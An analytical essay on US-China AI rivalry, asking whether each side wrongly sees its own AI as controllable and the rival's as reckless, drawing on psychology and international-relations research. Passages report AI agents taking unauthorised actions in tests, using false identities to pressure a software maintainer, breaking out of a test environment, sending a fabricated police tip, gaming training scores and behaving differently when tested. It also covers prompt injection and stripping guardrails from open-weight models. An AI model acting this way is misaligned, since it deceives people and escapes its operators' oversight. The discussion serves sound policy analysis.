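# Seeing the danger in a rival's AI instead of in AI itself

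## What does it mean to see the danger in the rival's AI?

On 10 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the United States and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, as part of a dialogue on shared risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports. The channel makes sense if both countries face the same hazard, but in the interview Bessent located the hazard in China's models.

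The danger can lie partly in AI itself and partly in a rival's AI, and a government can believe both. But it can also gradually come to believe that its own AI is under control and the rival's is the dangerous one, while the rival's government comes to believe the reverse. Each then blames the other for a problem neither has solved, and sees that problem as a reason to build faster and share less.

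The United States and China are the main case because they are rival superpowers that also build the world's most advanced AI systems, as Sheehan notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). In late 2026 China was still well behind in chips, probably by many years in Bessent's estimate, but Chinese models were reportedly closing the gap in cyber skills, according to an analyst of Asian cyber activity quoted in Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, their third meeting of the year, and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Days before, Washington had tightened its limits on Chinese access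 to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The talks on AI safety had so far produced few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

### Agents, guardrails and control

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. If its task is to find the weak points in a computer network, for example, it runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, with little or no human attention. An agent can therefore do damage itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

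Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that they cannot reliably stop or correct it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines it similarly, as a system acting with substantial autonomy and pursuing objectives that its operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. But people use the phrase loosely. Eurasia Review's opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* usefully distinguishes between a wrong recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed attempt to intervene, and a system that nobody can bring back under control.

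The best-documented events of 2026 belong low on that ladder. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts that one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for the products people buy. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, and they found no real-world harm.

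US agencies gave this sort of event a name in October 2026. In a control incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach the limits its operator has set. The agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. So if an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, a trick called prompt injection, the agencies treat the action as instructed. In an ordinary cyber incident a computer system is the target. In a control incident the AI is the source. (The agencies themselves write "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, because of a recent executive order that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. American officials' use of "SI" does not imply that such a thing already exists.)

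Misuse is a different problem, in which a person or state deliberately uses an AI system to do harm and the system does as its user asks. The main defence inside the model is its guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. How well they work depends partly on who runs the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch what customers do with it and cut them off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, the internal settings that shape the model's responses, so anyone can run a copy and remove the guardrails. Ding and Anderson report that hackers like these models for that reason. They cite researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, who said in October that attackers had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries.

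Removing a model's guardrails makes it more useful to a criminal, but does not by itself make it more likely to defy the criminal. Misuse and defiance are both harder to stop in an open-weight model, because nobody can recall its copies if a dangerous fault is discovered later.

Developers can't guarantee control of a model, mostly because they train its behaviour rather than write it line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central method, the training process scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. A high score also doesn't show why a model behaved as it did, and many different goals can produce the same good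 behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere. Developers would like to catch this by testing, but the most advanced models can frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes they act differently when they can tell.

Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that even the leading AI scientists, in Silicon Valley or in Shanghai, do not know how to make sure the technology stays safe as it grows more powerful. This is a weaker claim than predicting disaster. Rendall and colleagues say that none of their worst scenarios is certain, and they quote a 2023 review of the evidence whose author, Rose Hadshar, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The lack of a safety guarantee matters for a rivalry because it applies to both countries.

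### Four fears

When officials say that they worry about AI and a rival, they may have any of four things in mind.

| The fear | What goes wrong | Do both governments fear the same event? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI acts against everyone's intentions | People lose control of a system, and no state wanted the result | Yes |
| A hostile state uses AI well | Nothing malfunctions; the AI obeys the wrong people | No, since one government's plan is the other's injury |
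| A careless state loses control of its AI | People lose control of a system, and they are in the other country | They share the harm if it crosses the border, but each expects the other to cause it |
| A rival gets ahead | Nothing need go wrong at all | No, since one government's fear is the other's goal |

The clearest example of a shared fear is the fear of an AI that nobody directs. Writing from Beijing, Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, lists loss of control in military AI among the risks on which China and the United States have substantial common ground, along with the misuse of generative models and the vulnerability of critical infrastructure. Some AI failures are not shared risks. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, points out that if a self-driving car malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco, the damage is local, whereas a model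 that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers everyone.

Fear of misuse is harder to classify, because whether Washington and Beijing share it depends on who the user is. Each government fears that the other will use AI against it. These fears look alike, but they are about opposite events, so they offer little basis for a joint effort. The two governments can share a fear of misuse by third parties, since neither gains if a terrorist group gets AI's help with a pathogen.

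Falling behind is the plainest conflict of interest of the four. In June 2026, Bessent called it America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The fear has some basis, since even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, count being overtaken as one of its three dangers, along with war and the loss of human control. But a country that hurries to avoid being overtaken probably leaves itself less time to work out how to control what it builds. Officials who treat every AI danger as part of "the China threat" will find that trade-off hard to see.

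The central fear is that a careless rival will lose control of its AI. Technically, this is the same event as an AI acting against everyone's intentions in any other country. If an agent escapes a laboratory's test environment and spreads through other people's computers, the harm to them is the same whether the laboratory is in California or Hangzhou. An official who worries about the Hangzhou case has already accepted that people can lose control of such a system. He then has to show that his own country's laboratories know how to prevent this, and Sheehan's account of the science offers little evidence that they do.

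In practice, people easily confuse these fears. After hackers remotely defrosted the refrigerators of French supermarkets in October 2026, the French authorities accused Iran's Revolutionary Guard, while Bessent said that the attack had involved a Chinese model and that Chinese models are dangerous because they lack guardrails. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, a rebuttal in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objects that he gave no public technical evidence. If he and the French are both right, Iran misused a Chinese product, but China attacked nobody and no AI escaped anyone's control. A complaint against the company that released the model would be fair, but it would concern misuse, not whether Chinese developers can control their systems.

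### The belief as three claims

Seeing the danger in the rival's AI amounts to holding three claims:

1. Our AI is controllable.
2. Theirs is reckless.
3. Therefore we should go faster and trust them less.

The claim that our AI is controllable is partly an empirical one. Evaluators can measure how often agents exceed their limits under stated conditions, how soon staff notice, and whether an order to stop works. Between July and October 2026, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga. He thinks the true number is probably over 80, though his firm sells protection. About half of the cases reached an outside party, among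 them Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days. These cases count heavily against the strong version of the claim, that operators can rely on their agents to stay within limits, though they don't prove that American systems are beyond control. They count less against a modest version, that American companies find and correct most failures before they do serious harm.

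One could judge whether the rival is reckless by the precautions its laboratories take and by how its models behave in the same tests. The evidence on China is mixed. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke out of one of the UK institute's test environments, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. They also report that Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that China's commerce ministry has drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

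The claim about control concerns the machines, while the claim about recklessness concerns the people who build them. A careful laboratory can build a system that it cannot control, and a careless one can go years without causing serious harm because its models are too weak to do much. American laboratories may well test more thoroughly than Chinese ones, but their tests may still fall short of what the systems require. People in a rivalry can easily mistake being safer than the other side for being safe, because they judge everything by comparison.

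The conclusion needs premises of its own. *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Bessent called American laboratories "our shield against SI". A technical lead could plausibly protect against foreign hackers, but it is less obvious how it would protect against a rival's runaway system, or why hurrying would leave one's own systems as controllable as before. The advice to trust less is odd for a different reason: if the rival really is careless, an accident there is more likely, and early warning of it is more valuable. The conclusion could also be right even if both claims before it are wrong. A government might have sound military reasons to speed up even if its own AI were hard to control and its rival's laboratories were very cautious.

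So the three claims can be true or false in almost any combination, and believing all three is not in itself a mistake. But it is a mistake to believe the first two without evidence about both sides from similar tests, under similar conditions, with similar duties to disclose what went wrong. Governments rarely have such evidence. They know their own laboratories' precautions from the inside, but they know the rival mainly through its products, its failures and what it doesn't disclose. Sheehan expects that if leaders in both countries have no information about the other side's testing or guardrails, they will assume that it is sacrificing safety to a reckless race.

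Counting published incidents does not show whose AI is more dangerous. A Chinese official who reads about thirty unauthorised actions at American companies can conclude that the Americans are reckless, while an American official can take the same reports as proof of openness and wonder what Chinese companies are keeping quiet. If Chinese laboratories disclose fewer cases, it may be because their agents behave better, because they run fewer agents with less freedom, or because they publish less. Neither official can tell which from the count alone.

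## Do people overrate their own control of a risky technology?

An official who cannot tell from published incidents whose AI is safer will form a view anyway. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge risks they believe they control, and their work gives some idea of which side the official will favor. Their subjects were mostly students, gamblers and drivers, so the results may not apply to governments.

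### Chosen tickets

The illusion of control is the belief that one has more influence over an outcome than one does. Langer (1975) named it in *The Illusion of Control* and suggested that people become too confident in a game of pure chance when it has some features of a game of skill, such as a choice to make or an opponent to beat.

In her best-known experiment, Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets in the form of cards with pictures of football players. She let 27 of them choose a card and assigned cards to the other 26. Just before the draw, she asked what price they would take for their tickets. Clark and Wohl (2021) report in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* that the average was $8.67 for a chosen ticket and $1.96 for an assigned one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer also had people cut cards against an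 opponent who seemed either confident or nervous. They were surer of themselves against the nervous opponent, though the opponent's nerves couldn't affect the cards. An official who thinks a rival is incompetent could similarly mistake the rival's weakness for his own control.

But a high asking price doesn't prove that people misjudge the odds. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the choosers may have liked the player on the card, or dreaded selling a ticket that then won. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and published their analysis plans in advance. In the first nine, people who picked their own lottery numbers or chocolates were no more confident of a good result than people who got theirs at random. The measures could detect a difference when there was a reason for one. When the numbers actually had different odds, people who could choose bet 25 cents on average,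 compared with 20 cents for the rest.

Klusowski and colleagues found an apparent effect of choice only when they asked people for a percentage. They showed people identical boxes, one of which held a dollar. With three boxes, people who chose a box gave it a 35.6 per cent chance on average, while people who were assigned one gave it 32.1 per cent. Most people still gave their box exactly the probability expected by chance. The researchers traced the gap to a minority who chose a box because they already thought it was likelier to hold the dollar.

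Clark and Wohl, who study gambling, accept that choosing alone changes little. But they suspect that this refutes a straw man, since real gamblers come to the lottery counter with birthdays and unlucky sequences already in mind. Choice did have an effect in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002), where Wohl and Enzle found that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win. But the newer experiments are far larger than Langer's, and I think ignoring that would be too generous to her.

 

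If Klusowski and colleagues are right, a government that builds an AI system overrates its control of the system only when it already holds a false belief about its own engineers or institutions.

### Invulnerable students

Unrealistic optimism is a broader belief that bad things, controllable or not, are more likely to happen to other people. In the founding study, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of 42 events with their classmates' chances. Overall, they rated their chances above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones. Any one student might have been right, but as a group they were too optimistic, because a whole class can't be safer than its own average.

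In a second experiment, Weinstein had students list the things that affected their own chances, then showed the lists to other students. Reading the lists reduced the second group's optimism but did not eliminate it. Part of the bias therefore seems to come from knowing one's own precautions and not thinking about other people's. Governments are in a similar position because they rarely see the precautions taken in a rival's laboratories.

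Harris and Hahn, in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), a critique under Weinstein's own title, showed that people with no bias at all could produce the same pattern of answers. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain this with lung cancer, which about 6 per cent of people in Britain get. Suppose that everyone knew their own future. On the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely), the future patients would circle +3. The other 94 per cent might circle −1. The average answer would then be

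0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

which looks like optimism, although everyone answered correctly. To bring the average to zero, each future patient would have to circle a number above 15, and the scale stops at 3. Small samples make this worse, because they usually contain too few of the unlucky minority. People also tend to guess too high when they estimate how common a rare event is, and their own risk then looks low by comparison.

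If this explanation is correct, people should seem pessimistic about rare good events, since most people will never experience them, and several studies have found that they do. Harris and colleagues ran five studies designed to avoid the statistical problems and found no optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

One way to answer this objection is to follow individuals over time instead of averaging a group's answers. *Unrealistic optimism prompts risky behavior* (Medical Xpress, 2009) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 800 college students several times over two years about hangovers, memory loss and trouble with the police. The students who thought they were less likely than others to have a drinking problem were the most likely to run into problems later. The lung cancer arithmetic can't explain that result.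 But the study covers only one habit, and the case that people are generally optimistic about risk is now fairly weak.

### Drivers and passengers

The evidence on drivers is stronger. Ola Svenson (1981) asked 161 people in Sweden and the United States to rank their own driving safety or skill against the rest of their group. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with the other drivers in their state.

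| Share who placed themselves in the better half | Safety | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swedes, Svenson's study | 77% | 69% |
| Americans, Svenson's study | 88% | 93% |
| Americans, Koppel and colleagues, on a reconstruction of Svenson's scale | 93% | 91% |

When Koppel and colleagues added an option for exactly average, the share who claimed above-average skill fell to 78 per cent, but the share who claimed above-average safety barely changed. The rarity of accidents doesn't explain these figures, because only half of any group can be in its better half. The vagueness of the question may explain some of them, since a cautious driver may think good driving means caution and a quick one may think it means quick reactions, and each can be right by their own standard. "Safe AI" is at least as vague as "good driving". It can mean that a model obeys its operator, that it refuses to help criminals,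 or that it outputs nothing the state forbids.

Frank McKenna tested whether drivers are optimistic in general or only about what they control. For *It won't happen to me* (1993), he asked people how likely they were to have an accident, either as the driver or as a passenger. If they were optimistic in general, they should have rated their risk as below average in both roles. According to Doğan's *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relationship to Risk-Taking Behaviors* (2006), people thought themselves safer than average only when they imagined driving, and put their risk as passengers at about average. McKenna concluded that the evidence clearly favoured an illusion of control and gave no support to unrealistic optimism.

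Doğan found a similar gap between the two seats among 307 Turkish drivers, and those with a stronger illusion of control had been in more accidents. Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, pooled 27 samples and found that people who feel more control over an event are more optimistic about it, though the strength of the link varied with nationality and how researchers measured optimism.

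Horswill and McKenna later tested behaviour with video simulations of traffic, in an experiment that Doğan also recounts. People accepted higher speeds when they thought of themselves as the driver rather than a passenger, but they did not follow more closely or overtake more readily. The speed result is the closest the driving research comes to showing that people treat their own control as a reason to go faster.

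McKenna's conclusion has two problems. First, Harris and Middleton (1994) found that students rated their own risk lowest, followed by an acquaintance's, a friend's friend's and a typical student's, but their ratings of control did not follow that pattern. Social distance alone may therefore make other people look more at risk. The second problem follows from a point Harris and colleagues make about controllable events. People know whether they themselves drink or speed when they drive, but as passengers they know nothing about an unnamed driver, so even an unbiased person could reasonably give different answers for driving and for being a passenger.

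### When people underrate themselves

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control*, varied how much control people had over a task. People with little control overestimated it, as Langer would expect, but people with a great deal of control underestimated it. Langer had studied only situations with no control, where the only possible error is to overestimate. For AI, the direction of the error therefore depends on how much control developers actually have. If they have only partial control of their most advanced agents, they are more likely to overrate it, but they may well underrate their control of simple, well-tested products.

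Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, distinguish between how people judge their own performance and how they judge their rank against others, and find that the errors in these judgments often go in opposite directions. After a hard quiz, people tend to overrate their score but underrate their rank. After an easy quiz, they tend to do the reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own results imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses about others stay closer to what they expected beforehand.

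Controlling an advanced AI agent looks hard. On Moore and Healy's account, a developer who struggles with it should overrate his own success but still suspect that other laboratories are doing better. That is nearly the reverse of believing that our AI is controllable and theirs is reckless. Officials may still hold that belief because they think control is easy, since the AI products they use mostly follow instructions. Or their low opinion of the rival may come instead from how people explain the behaviour of groups they distrust.

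### From a person to a country

In 1971 Jones and Nisbett proposed that people explain their own actions by circumstances and other people's actions by character. For example, someone who trips might blame the pavement, while an onlooker thinks they are clumsy. Malle (2006), in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, pooled 173 studies and found almost no difference on average. But the difference appeared for negative events and reversed for positive ones. This fits a self-serving bias, in which people take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure.

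Pettigrew (1979), in *The Ultimate Attribution Error*, extended the idea to groups. He argued that prejudiced people blame an outgroup's bad behaviour on its character, and explain away its good behaviour as luck, special advantage, unusual effort, pressure from the situation or the work of an exceptional individual. They are more forgiving of their own group. An American official with this bias would blame a Chinese AI agent's escape on Chinese carelessness, but an American agent's escape on a badly configured test. If Tencent cut back a model's cyber functions before releasing it, the official would attribute this to fear of the regulator. A Chinese official could show the same bias against American developers.

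Later tests gave Pettigrew partial support. Hewstone (1990) reviewed 19 studies and found limited evidence that people favour their own group in this way, including by blaming an outgroup's failures on lack of ability. In Malaysia, Hewstone and Ward (1985) found that Malays explained behaviour in ways that favoured their own group, but ethnic Chinese did not. So the bias probably depends on the groups' standing and relations. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* is consistent with this. It found that people's optimism on behalf of outsiders varied with how warm and competent the outsiders seemed, and a government that regards its rival as hostile is unlikely to see it as warm.

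### Do governments make the same mistakes?

Kahneman and Renshon (2007), in *Why Hawks Win*, listed biases that psychologists had documented and concluded that all of them favoured hawks, the advisers who prefer confrontation to concession. Leaders who overrate their control expect to win, and leaders who attribute a rival's behaviour to its character may mistake fear for hostility. People also value a proposal less because the other side made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews thought worse of a real Israeli peace plan when they believed that Palestinians had written it. By the same reasoning, an American official might dismiss a sound safety proposal because it came from Beijing. Kahneman and Renshon argued that hawks' arguments persuade people more than they should, without claiming that hawks are always wrong.

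Dominic Johnson's *Overconfidence and War* (2004) makes a similar case from history, with examples such as the First World War and Vietnam. History is weak evidence for it, because a losing government looks overconfident in hindsight whatever it knew at the time. Johnson and colleagues therefore ran an experimental wargame in 2006. Players overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. But each person played alone, with no staff to contradict them.

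States have staff, and procedures meant to catch a leader's errors, but expertise alone is not much of a safeguard. In *Do expert drivers have a reduced illusion of superiority?* (2004), highly trained police drivers rated themselves above equally qualified colleagues by about as much as novices did. DeJoy's *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception* even found that optimism rose with driving experience.

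Procedures may reduce overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports against what happened. The forecasts were very accurate, and the analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Friedman (2025), however, tested nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners and found them heavily overconfident. Statements they called 90 per cent likely to be true were true less than 60 per cent of the time. The Canadian analysts were making official forecasts in their own field, while Friedman's officials were answering test questions alone, which may account for much of the difference.

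Good intelligence analysis would not solve the problem for AI, because intelligence agencies mainly assess foreigners. A government also needs someone to judge its own country's laboratories just as sceptically. Bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute do some of this, but ministers are free to ignore them.

Most of the research also comes from Western countries, so it is a better guide to American officials than to Chinese ones. Heine and Lehman (1995) found less unrealistic optimism among Japanese students than among Canadians, but Chinese officials may not resemble either group.

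### Evidence on AI itself

There is very little direct evidence that AI developers or officials overrate their own control. No published study seems to have asked American and Chinese developers or government officials to rate the safety of their own country's AI against the other's, and then checked their answers. Public statements are a poor substitute. When Bessent calls American laboratories a shield, he may believe it, or he may be defending a policy or reassuring voters. The incidents of 2026 show that companies did not fully control their agents, but not how much control they thought they had.

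To test whether laboratories overrate their own control, researchers could ask staff at each one to forecast how many times agents will exceed their limits over the next three months, at their own laboratory and at its rivals, and then compare the forecasts with the record. These events are common and easy to count. A survey about catastrophes would be less useful because they are rare, and the lung cancer arithmetic shows that answers about rare events can look too optimistic even when they are reasonable. Every laboratory might say that it was less likely than average to cause a catastrophe without overrating its control. American companies have disclosed enough cases to start the forecasting test, but Chinese companies could be included only if they reported theirs under the same rules.

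## How does an enemy image make the rival look reckless?

A government can overrate its control of its own AI without thinking that a rival is reckless, which is a separate judgement. Scholars of international relations have mostly studied the related question of how states decide that a rival is aggressive. Their theories apply imperfectly to AI, because a state can be aggressive or careless with AI without being both.

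### Frightened states and aggressive states

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described how two states that only want to be safe can come to treat each other as aggressors. He called this the spiral model, and it works roughly as follows:

1. A state that fears attack builds up its forces. It means them for defence, but most weapons also work in an attack.
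2. Its leaders know that they mean no harm, and assume that the rival knows it too.
3. The rival can see the weapons but not the intentions, so it builds up its own forces.
4. The first state's leaders can think of no innocent reason for the rival's build-up, so they take it as proof of hostility.
5. They respond with more weapons, and the rival's leaders reason about them in the same way.

NonZero Newsletter quotes Jervis as saying that states seeking security this way "get too much and too little". They get too much because they gain the means to attack, and too little because the rival's response leaves them less safe.

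Jervis built on two older writers. John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. With no world government to protect it, a state can never be sure what others will do later, so it gathers power, and the others then have to do the same. In Herz's account, this can happen without anyone being mistaken. In *History and Human Relations* (1951), the historian Herbert Butterfield described a mistake people do make. They feel their own fear vividly but can't feel the other side's fear of them, because they know they mean no harm.

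Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, says that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and separates tragedies from blunders. In a tragedy, leaders know that they are frightening the rival but see no other way to be safe. In a blunder, they wrongly expect threats to make the rival give way, or they don't realise that they are threatening it. American leaders made the second mistake in 1950, when their troops in Korea advanced towards the Yalu river and the leaders didn't see that China considered it vital to keep the troops away. Explaining the rival's fears to leaders might prevent a blunder, but it would do little about a tragedy, because those leaders already understand the fears.

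With AI, both apparent carelessness and apparent hostility could drive a spiral. If Washington rushes to put AI agents into its armed forces for fear that Beijing will do so first, American officials know what tests the agents had to pass, while Chinese officials mostly see the rush.

Jervis also described a second model, the deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and leaders go wrong by being too gentle. They make a concession and expect better behaviour in return, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When they finally stand firm, the rival doesn't believe them and may go far enough to start a war. Writers usually illustrate the spiral with 1914 and the deterrence model with the 1930s. Conciliation calms a frightened state but encourages an aggressive one, so a government that picks the wrong model will make its situation worse.

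A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lists conditions that make concessions to a rival more dangerous: the rival is an aggressor and knows it, it is strong, its demands are illegitimate, or what it gains lets it take more. Advanced chips meet the last condition because a country can use them to build better AI and better weapons, but a warning about a runaway agent does not. An American official who accepts the deterrence model could therefore refuse to sell China chips and still share incident reports with it.

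Some American analysts apply the model more broadly. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls Chinese diplomacy intransigent. It argues that near-equality with such a rival would set off a race to the bottom in standards, so the United States should seek decisive technical superiority. Xiao describes how such a policy looks from Beijing, where people widely believe that American talk of security conceals a plan to contain China. The CNAS advice will probably frighten Beijing more if fear is its main motive, but the advice is sounder if Beijing is mainly waiting for an advantage.

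### Dulles and the Soviet Union

To choose between the two models, officials have to judge the rival's intentions, and they rarely start with an open mind. The central message of Jervis's book, according to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, is that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. An enemy image is one such expectation, a fixed picture of a rival as hostile and untrustworthy, and people who hold it interpret whatever the rival does accordingly.

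Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, studied how John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, saw the Soviet Union. Holsti collected some 3,500 assertions about the country from several hundred of Dulles's speeches, press conferences and other public documents. He scored them on whether Dulles described Soviet policy as friendly or hostile, the country as strong or weak, its efforts as successful or failing, and the Soviet Union in general as good or bad. He then tracked the scores over time.

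When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. But his general opinion of the country hardly changed, and it had almost no correlation with how hostile he thought Soviet policy was. He explained friendlier behaviour as a sign that the country was in trouble. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, he attributed the cut to economic need and suggested that the men might go to work on deadlier weapons.

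An enemy image is hard to correct with evidence, because people who hold it see hostile acts as confirmation and friendly acts as signs that the rival is weak and that pressure is working. Political scientists call this the inherent bad faith model.

Holsti relied only on Dulles's public statements, and Dulles may have sounded harsher than he felt because he had an alliance to hold together and a Congress to persuade. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, also finds that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their perceptions of the Soviet Union, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Dulles's suspicion was not obviously wrong, since Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary that November. An enemy image can be accurate, but Dulles's way of reasoning would have made it very hard for him to find out if his was not.

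Richard Herrmann and three colleagues tested images experimentally in *Images in International Relations* (1997). They treated an image as a set of beliefs about whether another country is a threat or an opportunity, how powerful it is, and how its culture compares with one's own. An enemy is a threatening country of about equal power and cultural standing. The researchers gave students descriptions of countries that contained some of these features and asked them to judge the rest. The students tended to infer features that matched the stereotype, and their feelings about a country also affected which policies they preferred. Students answering a questionnaire are in a very different position from a secretary of state. But because the researchers controlled the descriptions, they could show that holding one belief about a country leads people to form others, which Holsti could not show from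 speeches.

In the classic enemy image, the rival's leaders are united, calculating and capable of elaborate plots. An official who sees China this way would not expect its leaders to lose control of their AI, and should be more inclined to call an escaped Chinese AI agent an attack than an accident. Recklessness fits better with another image that Herrmann and his colleagues studied, the "degenerate", a powerful country whose leaders are undisciplined and lack will. An official who considers Beijing both a master of long-term strategy and a careless developer of AI is mixing the two images. He could be right, since a state can plan a war well and test software badly, but he would need evidence of carelessness as well as of cunning.

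### Two countries with the same picture

In the summer of 1960 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, talked to people on trains and in parks and restaurants across the Soviet Union. He reported in *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961) that they saw America remarkably as Americans saw them. Each side believed that the other was the aggressor, that the other's government exploited and deceived its citizens, that most of those citizens did not really support it, that it could not be trusted, and that its policy verged on madness. The belief that the other side's policy verged on madness is the closest to today's charge of recklessness.

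Bronfenbrenner also described American schoolchildren looking at photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees. One child thought the trees were there to stop people from seeing beyond the road, and another thought they were planted to make work for prisoners. When asked why American roads have trees, the children mentioned shade and dust.

His report is suggestive, but the evidence is thin. He spoke to whoever would talk to him rather than to a representative sample, and Soviet citizens had good reason to be careful with a foreigner. Two sides can also hold matching views of each other without both views being equally false. If two people call each other liars, one of them may be right. If Washington and Beijing each call the other's AI reckless, the symmetry is a good reason to check both claims rather than dismiss them.

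Intelligence analysts use a similar term, mirror-imaging, for almost the opposite error, that of assuming the other side reasons as we do. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, warned against it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). A well-known case is India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which surprised American intelligence. The winning party had promised in its campaign to make India a nuclear power, but American analysts expected it to drop the promise, as an American party might. Hawks often accuse doves of this error. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (Baroch, 1982), a Heritage Foundation report on how Americans misunderstood the Soviet Union, dismisses the détente of the 1970s as an illusion.

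An official can misjudge a rival by thinking it too different from his own country or too similar, and he can make both errors in the same negotiation. Xiao writes that Western officials generally expect to build trust gradually, through rules and transparency, whereas Chinese officials more often think trust must exist before cooperation starts. Suppose an American negotiator offers mutual inspection of AI laboratories as a first step, and the Chinese side refuses. If he assumes that the Chinese think about trust as he does, he will conclude that they have something to hide, and this mirror-imaging will strengthen his enemy image of them.

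### Proposals from the wrong side

Kahneman and Renshon point out that people think less of a proposal when the other side made it, a tendency called reactive devaluation. In *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991), Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger report an early test in which researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. The researchers always presented the same plan but varied who they said had proposed it.

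| Supposed author of the plan | Share who thought it even-handed or good for the United States |
| --- | --- |
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader | 44% |

Reagan's name raised approval by 10 points compared with attribution to anonymous analysts, while Gorbachev's lowered it by 36. Most of the gap therefore came from distrust of the adversary rather than loyalty to the president.

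The second study in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found that Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side. The adversary could also be a government at home. Jewish hawks, like Arab participants, thought a proposal was bad for their own people and good for their opponents when they believed a dovish Israeli government had written it, but Jewish doves did not. A third study examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on its author, which would explain how the same words can seem generous from one government and threatening from another.

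People also judge a concession partly by how the adversary reacts to it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews rated a concession offered by Israel more favourably when they read in a news report that the Palestinians had rejected it.

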